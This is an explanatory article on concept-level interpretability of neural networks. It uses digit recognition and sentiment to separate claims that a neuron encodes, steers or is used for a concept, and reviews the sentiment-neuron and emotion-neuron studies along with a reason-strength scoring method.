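# Digit recognition and sentiment as test cases for concept-level explanations of neural networks

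## What a concept-level explanation claims, and why digits and sentiment are used to test it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its rules come from a training procedure, not a programmer. The procedure adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs are right, and the network can then work very well while its builders have little idea what any given unit does. Interpretability researchers try to find out. They often propose concept-level explanations, which are claims that a unit, or a group or weighted combination of units, represents something people have a name for, such as a plural noun or an angry tone.

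Researchers often first test a new method for finding concept-level explanations on a concept so simple that few people would dispute the labels. Two common choices are which digit a handwritten image shows and whether a text is positive or negative. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) uses both. For a small digit classifier, its method produces statements of the form "this neuron speaks with strength 2.36 for the image showing a 3". Judging such a number requires knowing what kind of claim it supports, and "this neuron represents the digit 3" can mean at least three different things.

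### Neurons, activations and concepts

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight set during training, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. If a network processes 1,000 images, each neuron has 1,000 activations. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, treat a neuron as a list of its activations over a dataset. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers, but what they mean is an open question.

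Some papers on language models also use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps for each piece of text. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it.

A concept is a property that people can name and that each input has or lacks, such as "shows a 3" or "is negative". In an experiment, it is a column of yes-or-no labels, one per input, that can be compared with the column of a neuron's activations. The two columns rarely match closely. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, and a concept may affect many neurons at once. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work on image networks in which a weighted combination of units matched a concept better than any single unit did. Such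 a combination is a direction, and everything below about single neurons also applies to directions.

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose someone says that a neuron in a digit classifier represents the digit 3. The weakest reading of this claim is that the neuron *encodes* the concept, meaning that a person who saw only its activation could guess better than chance whether the image shows a 3. An observational test is enough to check this. The experimenter runs labelled images through the network without changing anything inside it, and compares the neuron's activations on 3s with those on all other images.

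Sajjad and colleagues list several ways to score the comparison, including the overlap between the inputs that excite the neuron and the inputs that have the concept. Researchers can also train a probing classifier, a small separate classifier that predicts the label from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the usual inference that if the classifier does well, the network has learned information relevant to the property. With any score, researchers should test on images they didn't use to pick the neuron, and they should account for the base rate. About one digit image in ten shows a 3, so a rule that always answers "not a 3" is right about nine times out of ten.

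Networks encode a lot of information they do not need, though. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment on synthetic data in which a probe recovered a property from a network's activations well above chance, although the property was random noise with no bearing on the task the network was learning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the probing work of 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of that information.

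A stronger reading is that the neuron can *steer* the output. To test this, the experimenter intervenes by overwriting the neuron's activation and running the rest of the network with the new value. For the digit 3, one would take images of 7s, set the neuron to a high value and count how often the answer becomes 3. The test needs a control, such as an equally large change to randomly chosen neurons, because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network will alter some answers.

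The strongest reading is that the network uses the neuron, meaning that in normal operation its recognition of 3s depends on the information the neuron carries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion of this kind from Harding, which requires the system to use the information in the activations to perform its task. The classic test is ablation, which removes the neuron's information, for example by fixing its activation at zero or at its average. If the network uses the neuron, it should then get worse at recognizing 3s, and ideally not at much else.

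Made-up networks show that one of these claims can be true when another is false. If a neuron's activation is high on every 3 but all its outgoing connections have a weight of zero, it encodes the digit but can't steer the output. A neuron with a strong connection to the answer "3" but the same activation on every real image can steer the output without encoding anything. If two neurons carry an identical signal and the next layer takes whichever is larger, the network uses the pair, yet ablating either one alone changes nothing.

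Real networks produce such cases too. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a direction in the language model Gemma 2 2B that other researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. Pushing the model far along this direction, past the range seen on ordinary inputs, makes it decline almost every question about people or films it does not know. When Che and Li kept the value within that range, the model's behaviour barely changed.

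Their remedy is to intervene only with values that occur naturally, and it carries over to digits. Pair an image of a 3, called $c_1$, with an image of an 8, called $c_0$. Let $z_1$ and $z_0$ be the neuron's own activations on the two images, and let $s_{ij}$ be the network's score for "3", averaged over many such pairs, when the input is $c_i$ and the experimenter sets the neuron to $z_j$. With nothing disturbed, the 3s outscore the 8s by $s_{11}-s_{00}$. Two swaps then give two fractions of that difference:

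$$\text{installation}=\frac{s_{01}-s_{00}}{s_{11}-s_{00}},\qquad \text{removal}=\frac{s_{11}-s_{10}}{s_{11}-s_{00}}$$

Installation replaces the 8's activation with the 3's and measures how far the score for "3" rises, which tests steering within natural bounds. Removal replaces the 3's activation with the 8's and measures how far the score for "3" falls, which is evidence about whether the network uses the activation. A copy of the information elsewhere in the network can mask the effect of removal, so Che and Li add a rescue test, in which they disturb an earlier layer, restore the neuron's undisturbed value and measure how much of the behaviour returns. They take the larger of the removal and rescue effects as the strength of use. The results of the three tests can differ sharply. For directions separating known from unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B showed strong installation effects but weak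 removal and rescue effects, while Gemma showed stronger removal effects but weak installation and rescue effects.

A successful edit can also mislead by changing the answer through a route that the network had not been using. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where researchers edited a direction made of two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer.

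The literature does not use consistent terms for these claims, so it is safer to identify a paper's claim by what the experimenters did than by the verb they chose. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish whether a feature predicts sentiment, supports steering of sentiment, or mediates the model's own decision about it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, defines "steerability" as whether the model uses a signal for its decisions, which combines two of these claims.

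### The datasets

MNIST is the standard dataset for digits. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 by 28 grid of grey values with the digit scaled and centred. Different people wrote the training digits and the test digits. Each of the ten classes has about 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images, according to the *Dataset Card for MNIST* on Hugging Face.

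Digit recognition is easy. In LeCun and colleagues' table of error rates, a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the raw pixels, gets 12% of the test images wrong. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, gets 0.95% wrong, and a committee of 35 convolutional networks gets 0.23% wrong. Since a simple calculation on the pixels can recover most of the information about which digit an image shows, finding that a later layer encodes the digit is little evidence of what that layer contributed. The choice of test images also matters. The first 5,000, from Census Bureau employees, are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, from high-school students, so an experimenter who takes the probing dataset (the inputs on which an explanation is found or tested) from the front of the file gets a sample that is easier than the full test set.

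Sentiment experiments mostly use film reviews. SST-2 comes from a collection of 11,855 sentences, which its makers split into 215,154 distinct phrases, each judged by three people. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* lists 67,349 training examples, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing, with the test labels hidden. The training set is several times larger than the number of sentences because it includes fragments, such as "hide new secretions from the parental units", which is labeled negative for no obvious reason. Another version has 6,920 sentence labels, or 76,961 labels if phrases are counted. Hugging Face warns against comparing scores on that version with scores on the SST-2 in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests.

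The IMDB dataset, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, contains whole reviews rather than sentences. It has 25,000 highly polar reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, split evenly between positive and negative according to a course notebook on nbviewer. A review is labelled negative if the reviewer gave the film 4 out of 10 or less, and positive if the score was 7 or more. The documentation on Hugging Face states that no film has more than 30 reviews and that the training and test sets share no films, so a network cannot do well by memorising titles and actors.

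Both review datasets leave out neutral texts, which makes the labels cleaner. But if every text is either positive or negative, no observational test on these texts can distinguish a neuron that detects negativity from one that detects a lack of praise. The digit data doesn't have this problem, because "not a 3" covers nine quite different shapes.

### Why experimenters choose these concepts

The most obvious reason to use digits and sentiment is that their datasets are already labeled. An observational test requires knowing, for every input, whether the concept is present. For sarcasm or deception, someone would first have to build the labels, and a failed test might then result from bad labels as easily as from a bad explanation.

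A digit classifier also contains ten neurons whose meaning is known in advance. Its last layer has one output neuron per digit, and training pushes the neuron for 3 to be high on 3s and low on other digits. An explanation method can therefore be checked against a known answer. Hornischer and Leitgeb did this, and for each digit their score was strongly in favour for that digit's output neuron and strongly against for the other nine. Failing this check would be a serious problem for a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method works. Their network classified more than 99% of test images correctly, and at that accuracy almost any sensible comparison of activations with labels should find the right output neuron.

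The effect of an intervention on these tasks can be measured by counting how often the answer changes, such as from 3 to 8 or from positive to negative, without grading free text. The count means different things in the two tasks, however, because a sentiment classifier that stops answering "positive" can only answer "negative", while a digit classifier that stops answering 3 has nine other possible answers.

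Researchers use digits and sentiment partly for practical reasons. Hornischer and Leitgeb started with MNIST because their method was new and digit recognition is a classic task. They chose sentiment because it was well studied and had datasets and baselines available, and they ran that experiment on a language model small enough for a laptop. Small networks also let an experimenter score every neuron instead of a sample.

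Digits and sentiment are also appealing as a pair because a method that works on both images and text, in two different kinds of network, looks general. Success on both is modest evidence that it is. But both tasks have few classes, clean labels and a concept that the network's answer has to express, and an explanation method might depend on any of these.

### Other work that pairs images with sentiment

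Seven years before Hornischer and Leitgeb, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, set an image network beside a sentiment network. They wanted to measure how much a neuron inside the network contributes to a prediction. They built on integrated gradients, a method that moves from a blank baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) to the real input $x$ in small steps and adds up how strongly the output $F$ reacts to each pixel along the way. Their measure, conductance, keeps only the part of this effect that passes through a chosen neuron $y$:

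$$\mathrm{Cond}^{y}(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The conductances of a layer's neurons add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so they divide the whole prediction among those neurons, and some shares can be negative.

The image network sorted photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied its filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. They ablated filters in order of conductance on 100 images, and ablating an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters changed its answer. When they chose filters by a rival measure called internal influence, ablating the top ten changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 images. This comparison makes the result decent evidence that the network uses the filters with high conductance.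 They also tested encoding by training simple classifiers on a handful of filters. With five filters chosen by conductance, the classifiers reached about 69% accuracy over four sets of five categories, compared with 47% for filters chosen by activation.

Sentiment gave them something that the photographs did not, a clear sign. A filter in a sentiment network pushes the verdict up or down, and a measure that gets the direction wrong stands exposed. On the sentiment network internal influence had a correlation of −0.43 with the actual effect of ablating a filter, while conductance reached 0.88. On photographs the rival's correlation had been a respectable-looking 0.49. (A third measure, gradient times activation, did better than conductance on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the test itself, since ablating one filter at a time is nearly the same calculation.)

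Across some 4,000 review sentences, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the 256 filters contributed to either positive or negative predictions, but seldom to both. They also picked out three filters with high conductance for the phrase "not good" and listed the other sentences in which these filters scored highly. Many contained negations or weakened praise, though there were some errors. A similar search for "not bad" gave cleaner results. They took this to suggest that the network has filters dedicated to negation. However, they relied on reading selected sentences, and ablating those filters on sentences with and without negation would have been a stronger test.

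Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, came to the same two concepts from another side. They wanted to explain a layer from its weights alone, without running any inputs through it. Ordinary layers make this difficult, so they used bilinear layers, which compute two sets of weighted sums and multiply them entry by entry. For any output of interest, such as the score for a 5, the contribution of such a layer can then be written exactly as

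$$x^{T}Qx=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^{T}x)^2$$

where the matrix $Q$ comes from the weights. Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a pattern that the layer compares with its input, and the sign of $\lambda_i$ says whether a match counts for the digit or against it.

MNIST suited this because the output directions have known meanings and people can look at the patterns. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns pick out the horizontal top stroke and the next two pick out the bottom of the figure, while the negative patterns include an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should not have one. Because it is easy to read too much into such pictures, Pearce and colleagues also tested the patterns. They discarded all but a handful per digit and lost only about 0.01% in accuracy, which suggests that the network uses the ones they kept. They also steered the network through its input, using a mask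 built from a pattern for the digit 3. Laying the mask over other images produced more false 3s than laying randomly scrambled versions of it, which served as a control.

Pearce and colleagues take their sentiment example from a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. The units are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each of a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. One direction makes words like "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely after a negation. They found from the weights that it works roughly as an AND gate, which needs both a negation and a direction that favours negative words. Neither has much effect alone. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the direction's activation, or 0.76 over the inputs on which it was active. The circuit is easy to check against common sense because readers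 know how "not" changes the meaning of "bad". Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, so it shows that such a mechanism can be read from weights, but not how often.

Neither paper sorts its results into encoding, steering and use, and neither does most work on digits and sentiment. The best-known early case is a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained on product reviews. Readers can ask which of the three claims the researchers tested in that case and in each experiment after it.

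## The sentiment neuron in a network trained on product reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict text, without any labels, would come to represent something as abstract as sentiment. They did not set out to find a sentiment neuron. They suspected that earlier attempts had done poorly partly because of the training text. Tracking whether a customer liked a product does little to help a network predict the text of novels, so they trained theirs on reviews.

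### How the neuron turned up

The network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. In English, a byte is nearly always one character. The network was recurrent, meaning it read one byte at a time and carried a running summary forward. This summary was a list of 4,096 numbers, one per neuron, which the network used to predict the next byte. Training took a month on four graphics processors.

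Radford and colleagues then froze the network and built a sentiment classifier on top of it. They ran each labelled review through the network, took the 4,096 values left after the last byte, and squashed each into the range from −1 to 1. The classifier computes a weighted sum of these values and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Fitting it means choosing weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

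$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{4096}|w_j|$$

where $h_i$ is the list of values for review $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The first sum grows with wrong or hesitant answers. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges for every weight that is not zero, so the fitted classifier keeps only neurons that improve its answers enough to pay for themselves.

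The classifier reached 91.8% on SST, the film-review sentences, beating the previous best of 90.2% from an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the announcement accompanying the paper, it needed only 11 labelled examples to match an older network trained on 6,920. An L1 penalty helps most with small samples when most of the inputs are irrelevant, so this result led the team to examine the weights. They found that the classifier used surprisingly few neurons, and that one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself.

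This neuron's final values on the full-length IMDB reviews formed two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single threshold between the humps classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues concluded that the one neuron held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

OpenAI also tracked the neuron's value as the network read. It changed sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and often changed again at the end of a phrase. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

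### Writing reviews with the neuron held fixed

A network that predicts the next byte can also generate text by repeatedly picking a byte according to its prediction and feeding that byte back in as input. As the network generated reviews, Radford and colleagues overwrote the sentiment neuron's value at every step, setting it to 1 for some reviews and −1 for others. OpenAI described this as "a direct dial" for sentiment.

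The paper's evidence is five sample reviews for each setting. With the neuron at 1, the network produced "Best hammock ever!" and four other mostly favourable reviews. With the neuron at −1, it produced complaints about broken products and the phrase "A waste of time and money", but one sample opens with "Great little item" and another with "great product but no seller".

Radford and colleagues describe the samples as random, and a reader can easily see the difference between the two groups. But the researchers did not count how many reviews were positive at each setting, and they give no samples written with the neuron left alone or with a different neuron held fixed. The experiment is therefore good reason to think that the neuron can steer the output, but it does not show how reliably, or whether other neurons would do as well. The neuron's value also normally changes from character to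 character, but here they held it at one extreme for a whole review. Che and Li later found this kind of setting misleading in Gemma.

### Leaving the neuron out of the classifier

Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that one neuron held nearly all the information about sentiment. They used the network that Radford and colleagues had released and also trained a copy from scratch. The neuron was not an accident of one training run, because their copy and an earlier one by Nvidia each had a strongly predictive neuron too, although in both copies the sign was reversed, with high values for negative reviews.

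Donnelly and Roegiest used the released network to train three classifiers on each of four datasets. The first classifier used all the neurons, the second used all except the sentiment neuron, and the third used only the sentiment neuron. Two of the datasets were MR, which consists of short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and CR, which consists of customer reviews from Amazon.

| Accuracy (%) | All neurons | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
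|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| MR | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| CR | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

(The IMDB figures differ slightly from the 2017 ones because Donnelly and Roegiest divided the data and fitted the classifiers afresh.)

Leaving the neuron out never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, which is about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the neuron hinders the classifier there, but the rise is too small to support that.

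Using the neuron alone lowered accuracy by about three points on each of the short-text datasets. On SST, errors rose from roughly 8 in 100 sentences to more than 11. Accuracy fell by less than one point on IMDB, the dataset on which Radford and colleagues had compared the neuron with the full set.

### Sufficient and necessary neurons

$A(S)$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on a set of neurons $S$, and $u$ is the sentiment neuron. The neuron is sufficient for predicting sentiment if $A(\{u\})$ is close to $A(\text{all})$, and necessary if $A(\text{all without }u)$ is clearly lower than $A(\text{all})$. On IMDB, the sentiment neuron is nearly sufficient, since a classifier trained on it alone reaches 91.46% accuracy, compared with 92.28% for all 4,096 neurons. It is not necessary, because the other 4,095 neurons reach 91.77%.

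The same information can be present in more than one place, so a group of neurons can contain a lot of information about sentiment and still add little accuracy when combined with others. Radford and colleagues concluded that the other neurons contained little about sentiment because adding all of them to the sentiment neuron raised accuracy by only 0.58 points. This does not follow, since the 0.58 points measure only how much the other neurons add once the sentiment neuron is included. By the same reasoning, one could conclude that almost all the information is in the other neurons, because adding the sentiment neuron to them raises accuracy by only 0.51 points.

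Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal. Had they kept the old one and set the neuron to zero, accuracy might have fallen a good deal, because the old classifier gave that neuron a large weight. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ran both tests on a translation network, using a classifier that predicted the part of speech of English words. It scored 93.5% with all the neurons. When they kept only the tenth of the neurons that it ranked lowest and set the rest to zero, it scored 15.8%. A new classifier trained on that same tenth scored 80.6%. Zeroing measures how much one classifier depended on the missing neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest wanted to know what information was still available without them, which retraining measures, so retraining was the right choice.

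### One neuron against a hundred

Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained a classifier on each, using SST. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron's 88.52%, which fell in the lower tail of the scores. A random set of 100 from the 4,096 neurons has only about a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so its inclusion can't explain why most sets did better.

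This is fair evidence against the claim that the sentiment neuron holds nearly all the sentiment information, but it is a poor measure of how unusual the neuron is, because many weak neurons together can match a strong one. Suppose a neuron's values on positive and on negative reviews form two bell curves of equal width $\sigma$ whose centres are $d$ apart. A threshold halfway between them classifies a review correctly with probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An accuracy of 88.52% corresponds to $d/\sigma\approx 2.4$. If we add up 100 neurons with a much smaller separation $d_1$ and independent errors, the separation grows by a factor of 100 but the spread only by a factor of 10, so the sum matches the sentiment neuron if $d_1/\sigma\approx 0.24$. A neuron that weak is right only about 55% of the time alone.

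Real neurons in one network make some of the same errors, so they would have to be somewhat more accurate than assumed here. Still, the calculation shows that a hundred mediocre neurons can together predict better than an excellent one. A fairer test is to compare the sentiment neuron with other single neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each neuron by itself and found many that predicted sentiment badly and some that rivalled the sentiment neuron. This suggests that the sentiment neuron was one of a small group of good predictors. The L1 penalty may have made it look more exceptional than it was, because when several inputs carry nearly the same information, the penalty can lead the classifier to put the weight on one of them and drop the rest.

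### Adding "Wonderful" to the end of a review

Radford and colleagues had recorded the neurons' values only after the last byte of a text, and they noted that on long documents their network's output seemed to depend mostly on the last few sentences. To test how strong this effect was, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review, kept the original labels, and measured accuracy again. Then they did the same with "Terrible". For comparison, they also trained classifiers on each neuron's average value over the whole review. Both kinds of classifier used all 4,096 neurons.

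| Dataset and words added | Final values: original | + "Wonderful" | + "Terrible" | Average values: original | + "Wonderful" | + "Terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 word | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 | 88.03 | 89.13 | 89.02 |
| MR, 1 word | 87.52 | 57.22 | 59.52 | 82.97 | 82.88 | 83.63 |
| CR, 1 word | 91.38 | 77.06 | 48.01 | 89.52 | 90.05 | 90.98 |
| IMDB, 1 word | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 | 92.82 | 92.87 | 92.91 |
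| IMDB, 10 words | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 | 92.82 | 89.73 | 92.68 |

A single word lowered the final-value classifier's accuracy on SST from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, one word did little, but ten words had the same effect. Averaging protects the classifier because the last word makes up only a small part of the average, but it also lowered accuracy on the original short reviews.

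The test exposes a serious weakness in the classifier, which matters to anyone who wants to use it on social media posts. It is weaker evidence about the sentiment neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest do not report scores for the neuron alone on the altered reviews, and the collapse could come partly from other neurons. The neuron is probably affected too, given how far its value moves on words like "best".

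If so, the neuron may be working correctly and the label may be wrong. Radford and colleagues described it as a running estimate of the *local* sentiment of a review. The tone of the current passage helps a network predict the next character, and after "Wonderful" that tone is favourable, whatever the customer thought of the film. At the end of an ordinary review, "the review is positive" and "the text just now was positive" usually agree, so testing on ordinary reviews can't show which one the neuron tracks. Adding a word makes them disagree. Changing the input in this way can therefore correct an explanation that fits almost every natural example.

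### Whether the network uses the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest removed inputs only from a classifier they had built themselves. The language model stayed intact and still computed the sentiment neuron. Their result shows that the sentiment information is duplicated, but it does not show that the language model does not use the neuron when it predicts or generates text.

The two questions can have different answers because the language model predicts the next byte through its own connections from the 4,096 neurons, which were trained without sentiment labels. Those connections could rely heavily on the sentiment neuron and hardly at all on the duplicates, or the reverse, without changing the accuracies in the first table. Dalvi and colleagues saw such a mismatch in their translation network. Removing the neurons that their classifiers had ranked highest for grammar and meaning harmed the translations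 less than removing neurons chosen because they recurred in separately trained networks.

The 2017 writing experiment is the only evidence in either paper about the running network, and it tests whether the neuron can steer sentiment, not whether the network uses the neuron. Testing use would require ablating the neuron while the network reads new reviews and measuring how much worse it predicts the next byte, especially at words that express an opinion. Ablating other single neurons would serve as the control. Neither paper reports such a test. Together, the papers provide good evidence that the neuron encodes sentiment and examples of it steering sentiment, but they leave open whether the network uses it.

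### Later work on sentiment and emotion neurons

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks for most language tasks, and researchers now usually look for sentiment in sets of neurons or in directions. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, however, that even a single direction may miss part of it. Researchers also intervene in the running model more often, as Hornischer and Leitgeb did when they steered sentiment in a small Qwen model.

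*Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2017 idea to six emotions in Llama 3.1. Lee and colleagues measured how often each neuron was active on dialogues of each emotion and kept the 1% whose activity was most concentrated, as measured by entropy. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this gave 1,598 neurons for disgust, and masking them cut the model's accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Masking the happiness neurons barely changed accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, masking the disgust neurons had almost no effect on disgust. Lee and colleagues warn against concluding from such a null result that the neurons do not exist, because other neurons may compensate.

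Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, selected neurons in the same 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way, but used a different collection of dialogues. Setting these neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, including disgust. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to redundancy and designed a gentler mask, which they applied to a different selection of neurons. It lowered accuracy on all six emotions by roughly 8 to 14 points. But they tuned this mask on separate data, strengthening it whenever accuracy did not fall. Tuning of this kind will tend to produce a drop in accuracy, so the results mean little without a comparison to an equally tuned mask on randomly chosen neurons.

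The trouble may lie in how both teams chose their neurons. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared several selection rules on three models that recognise emotions in speech. Neurons chosen by the entropy rule gave erratic results. It worked better to compare a neuron's rate of activity on one emotion with its average over all emotions, or with its rate on the emotion that ranked second. Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons that these better rules ranked highest for an emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 12 to 15 points. Accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than 2 points on average, and zeroing random sets of the same size changed accuracy by about half a point at most. These two controls make the result much better evidence that a model uses the chosen neurons than anything in the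 earlier papers on the sentiment neuron. Steering by amplifying the same neurons had a weaker effect, raising accuracy by only 2 to 3 points.

How many neurons matter depends on what is being measured. *Do LLMs "Feel"? (2025)* reports that zeroing the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced a language model's internal score for an emotion, and that zeroing up to 128 per layer had little additional effect. The score measures how far the model's residual stream points in a direction associated with the emotion, so a lower score does not by itself show that the model's output has changed.

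Single neurons have come back into favour. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which cites the sentiment neuron as an early case, found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with the same permitted rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text but a larger number of them, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

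None of this work claims that a readable neuron must be the only place where a network stores a piece of information. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, but that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used selected neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

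## Scoring how strongly a neuron speaks for a digit

Radford and colleagues, and later Donnelly and Roegiest, trained classifiers on the sentiment neuron's activations to find out what it encodes. Hornischer and Leitgeb score neurons without any further training. They run labelled inputs through a network, record every neuron's activations, and calculate one number for each pairing of a neuron with a statement such as "the image shows a 3". They say that the neuron speaks for the statement if the number is positive and against it if the number is negative. They followed this observational test with interventions.

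### A theory of reasons applied to neurons

The formula comes from a work of philosophy, *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons. An Axiomatic Account* (Leitgeb 2026), which proposes axioms for reasons to believe something, such as black clouds as a reason to believe it will rain. Each reason has a numerical strength, which determines the factor by which a rational person should multiply the odds of the proposition. The axioms imply that reasons behave like physical forces, which are vectors and combine by addition. A neuron's activations over many inputs also form a vector, and Hornischer and Leitgeb treat that vector as a reason.

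Hornischer and Leitgeb were also motivated by Chalmers (2025), who asked researchers in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to explain AI systems in terms of whole propositions and attitudes to them, such as belief and desire. Chalmers argued that concepts alone leave too much open, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers's long-term goal is a running log of a system's beliefs and goals, ideally with the reasons for each. Chalmers wrote that no broad and reliable techniques for this existed yet, and Hornischer and Leitgeb offer their method as a first step.

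The digit experiment tests only a small part of that programme. "The image shows a 3" is a proposition, but each image has exactly one digit label, so the proposition works just like a concept. Success on this experiment is no evidence that the method could separate two propositions built from the same concepts.

### The formula, with an example

The method starts with a finite set of worlds, which are situations the network might face. In the digit experiment, a world is an image with its label, and Hornischer and Leitgeb drew 1,024 of them from the MNIST test set. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so "the image shows a 3" is the set of roughly 100 images labeled 3. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations on the 1,024 images.

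Each world $w$ starts with a probability $b(w)$, and here all worlds are equally likely. The method multiplies each world's probability by $e^{a(w)}$, where $a(w)$ is the neuron's activation there, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probability of a proposition $A$ is then

$$b'(A)=\frac{\sum_{w\in A}e^{a(w)}\,b(w)}{\sum_{w\in W}e^{a(w)}\,b(w)}$$

where $W$ is the set of all worlds. The reason strength is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of $A$ have changed:

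$$D(A)=\frac12\log\left(\frac{b'(A)/b'(\text{not }A)}{b(A)/b(\text{not }A)}\right)$$

Suppose there are only four worlds, two of which show a 3.

| World | Shows a 3 | Activation | Weight $e^{a}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | no | −1 | 0.37 |

The odds of a 3 start at 1 to 1. After weighting, they are 10.11 to 1.37, or 7.39 to 1. Since 7.39 is $e^2$, the strength is half the exponent, which is 1. The half sets a convenient unit by giving the elementary reason for a proposition a strength of exactly 1. Hornischer and Leitgeb define this reason as the vector that is 1 wherever the proposition is true and −1 wherever it is false.

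When all worlds are equally likely, the formula reduces to half the logarithm of the ratio of the average of $e^a$ over the 3s to its average over all other images. The base rate cancels out, so a neuron's strength isn't lowered by the fact that only a tenth of the images show a 3. The strength for "not a 3" is always the strength for "a 3" with the sign reversed.

In Hornischer and Leitgeb's example, a neuron speaks for the digit 3 with strength 2.36. This means that the odds of a 3 rise by a factor of $e^{4.72}$, or about 112, from 1:9 to about 12:1, which is a probability of 93%. This is the chance of getting a 3 when drawing one of the 1,024 images at random with the new weights. It is different from the chance that an image shows a 3 given the neuron's activation on that image, which is what a classifier would estimate.

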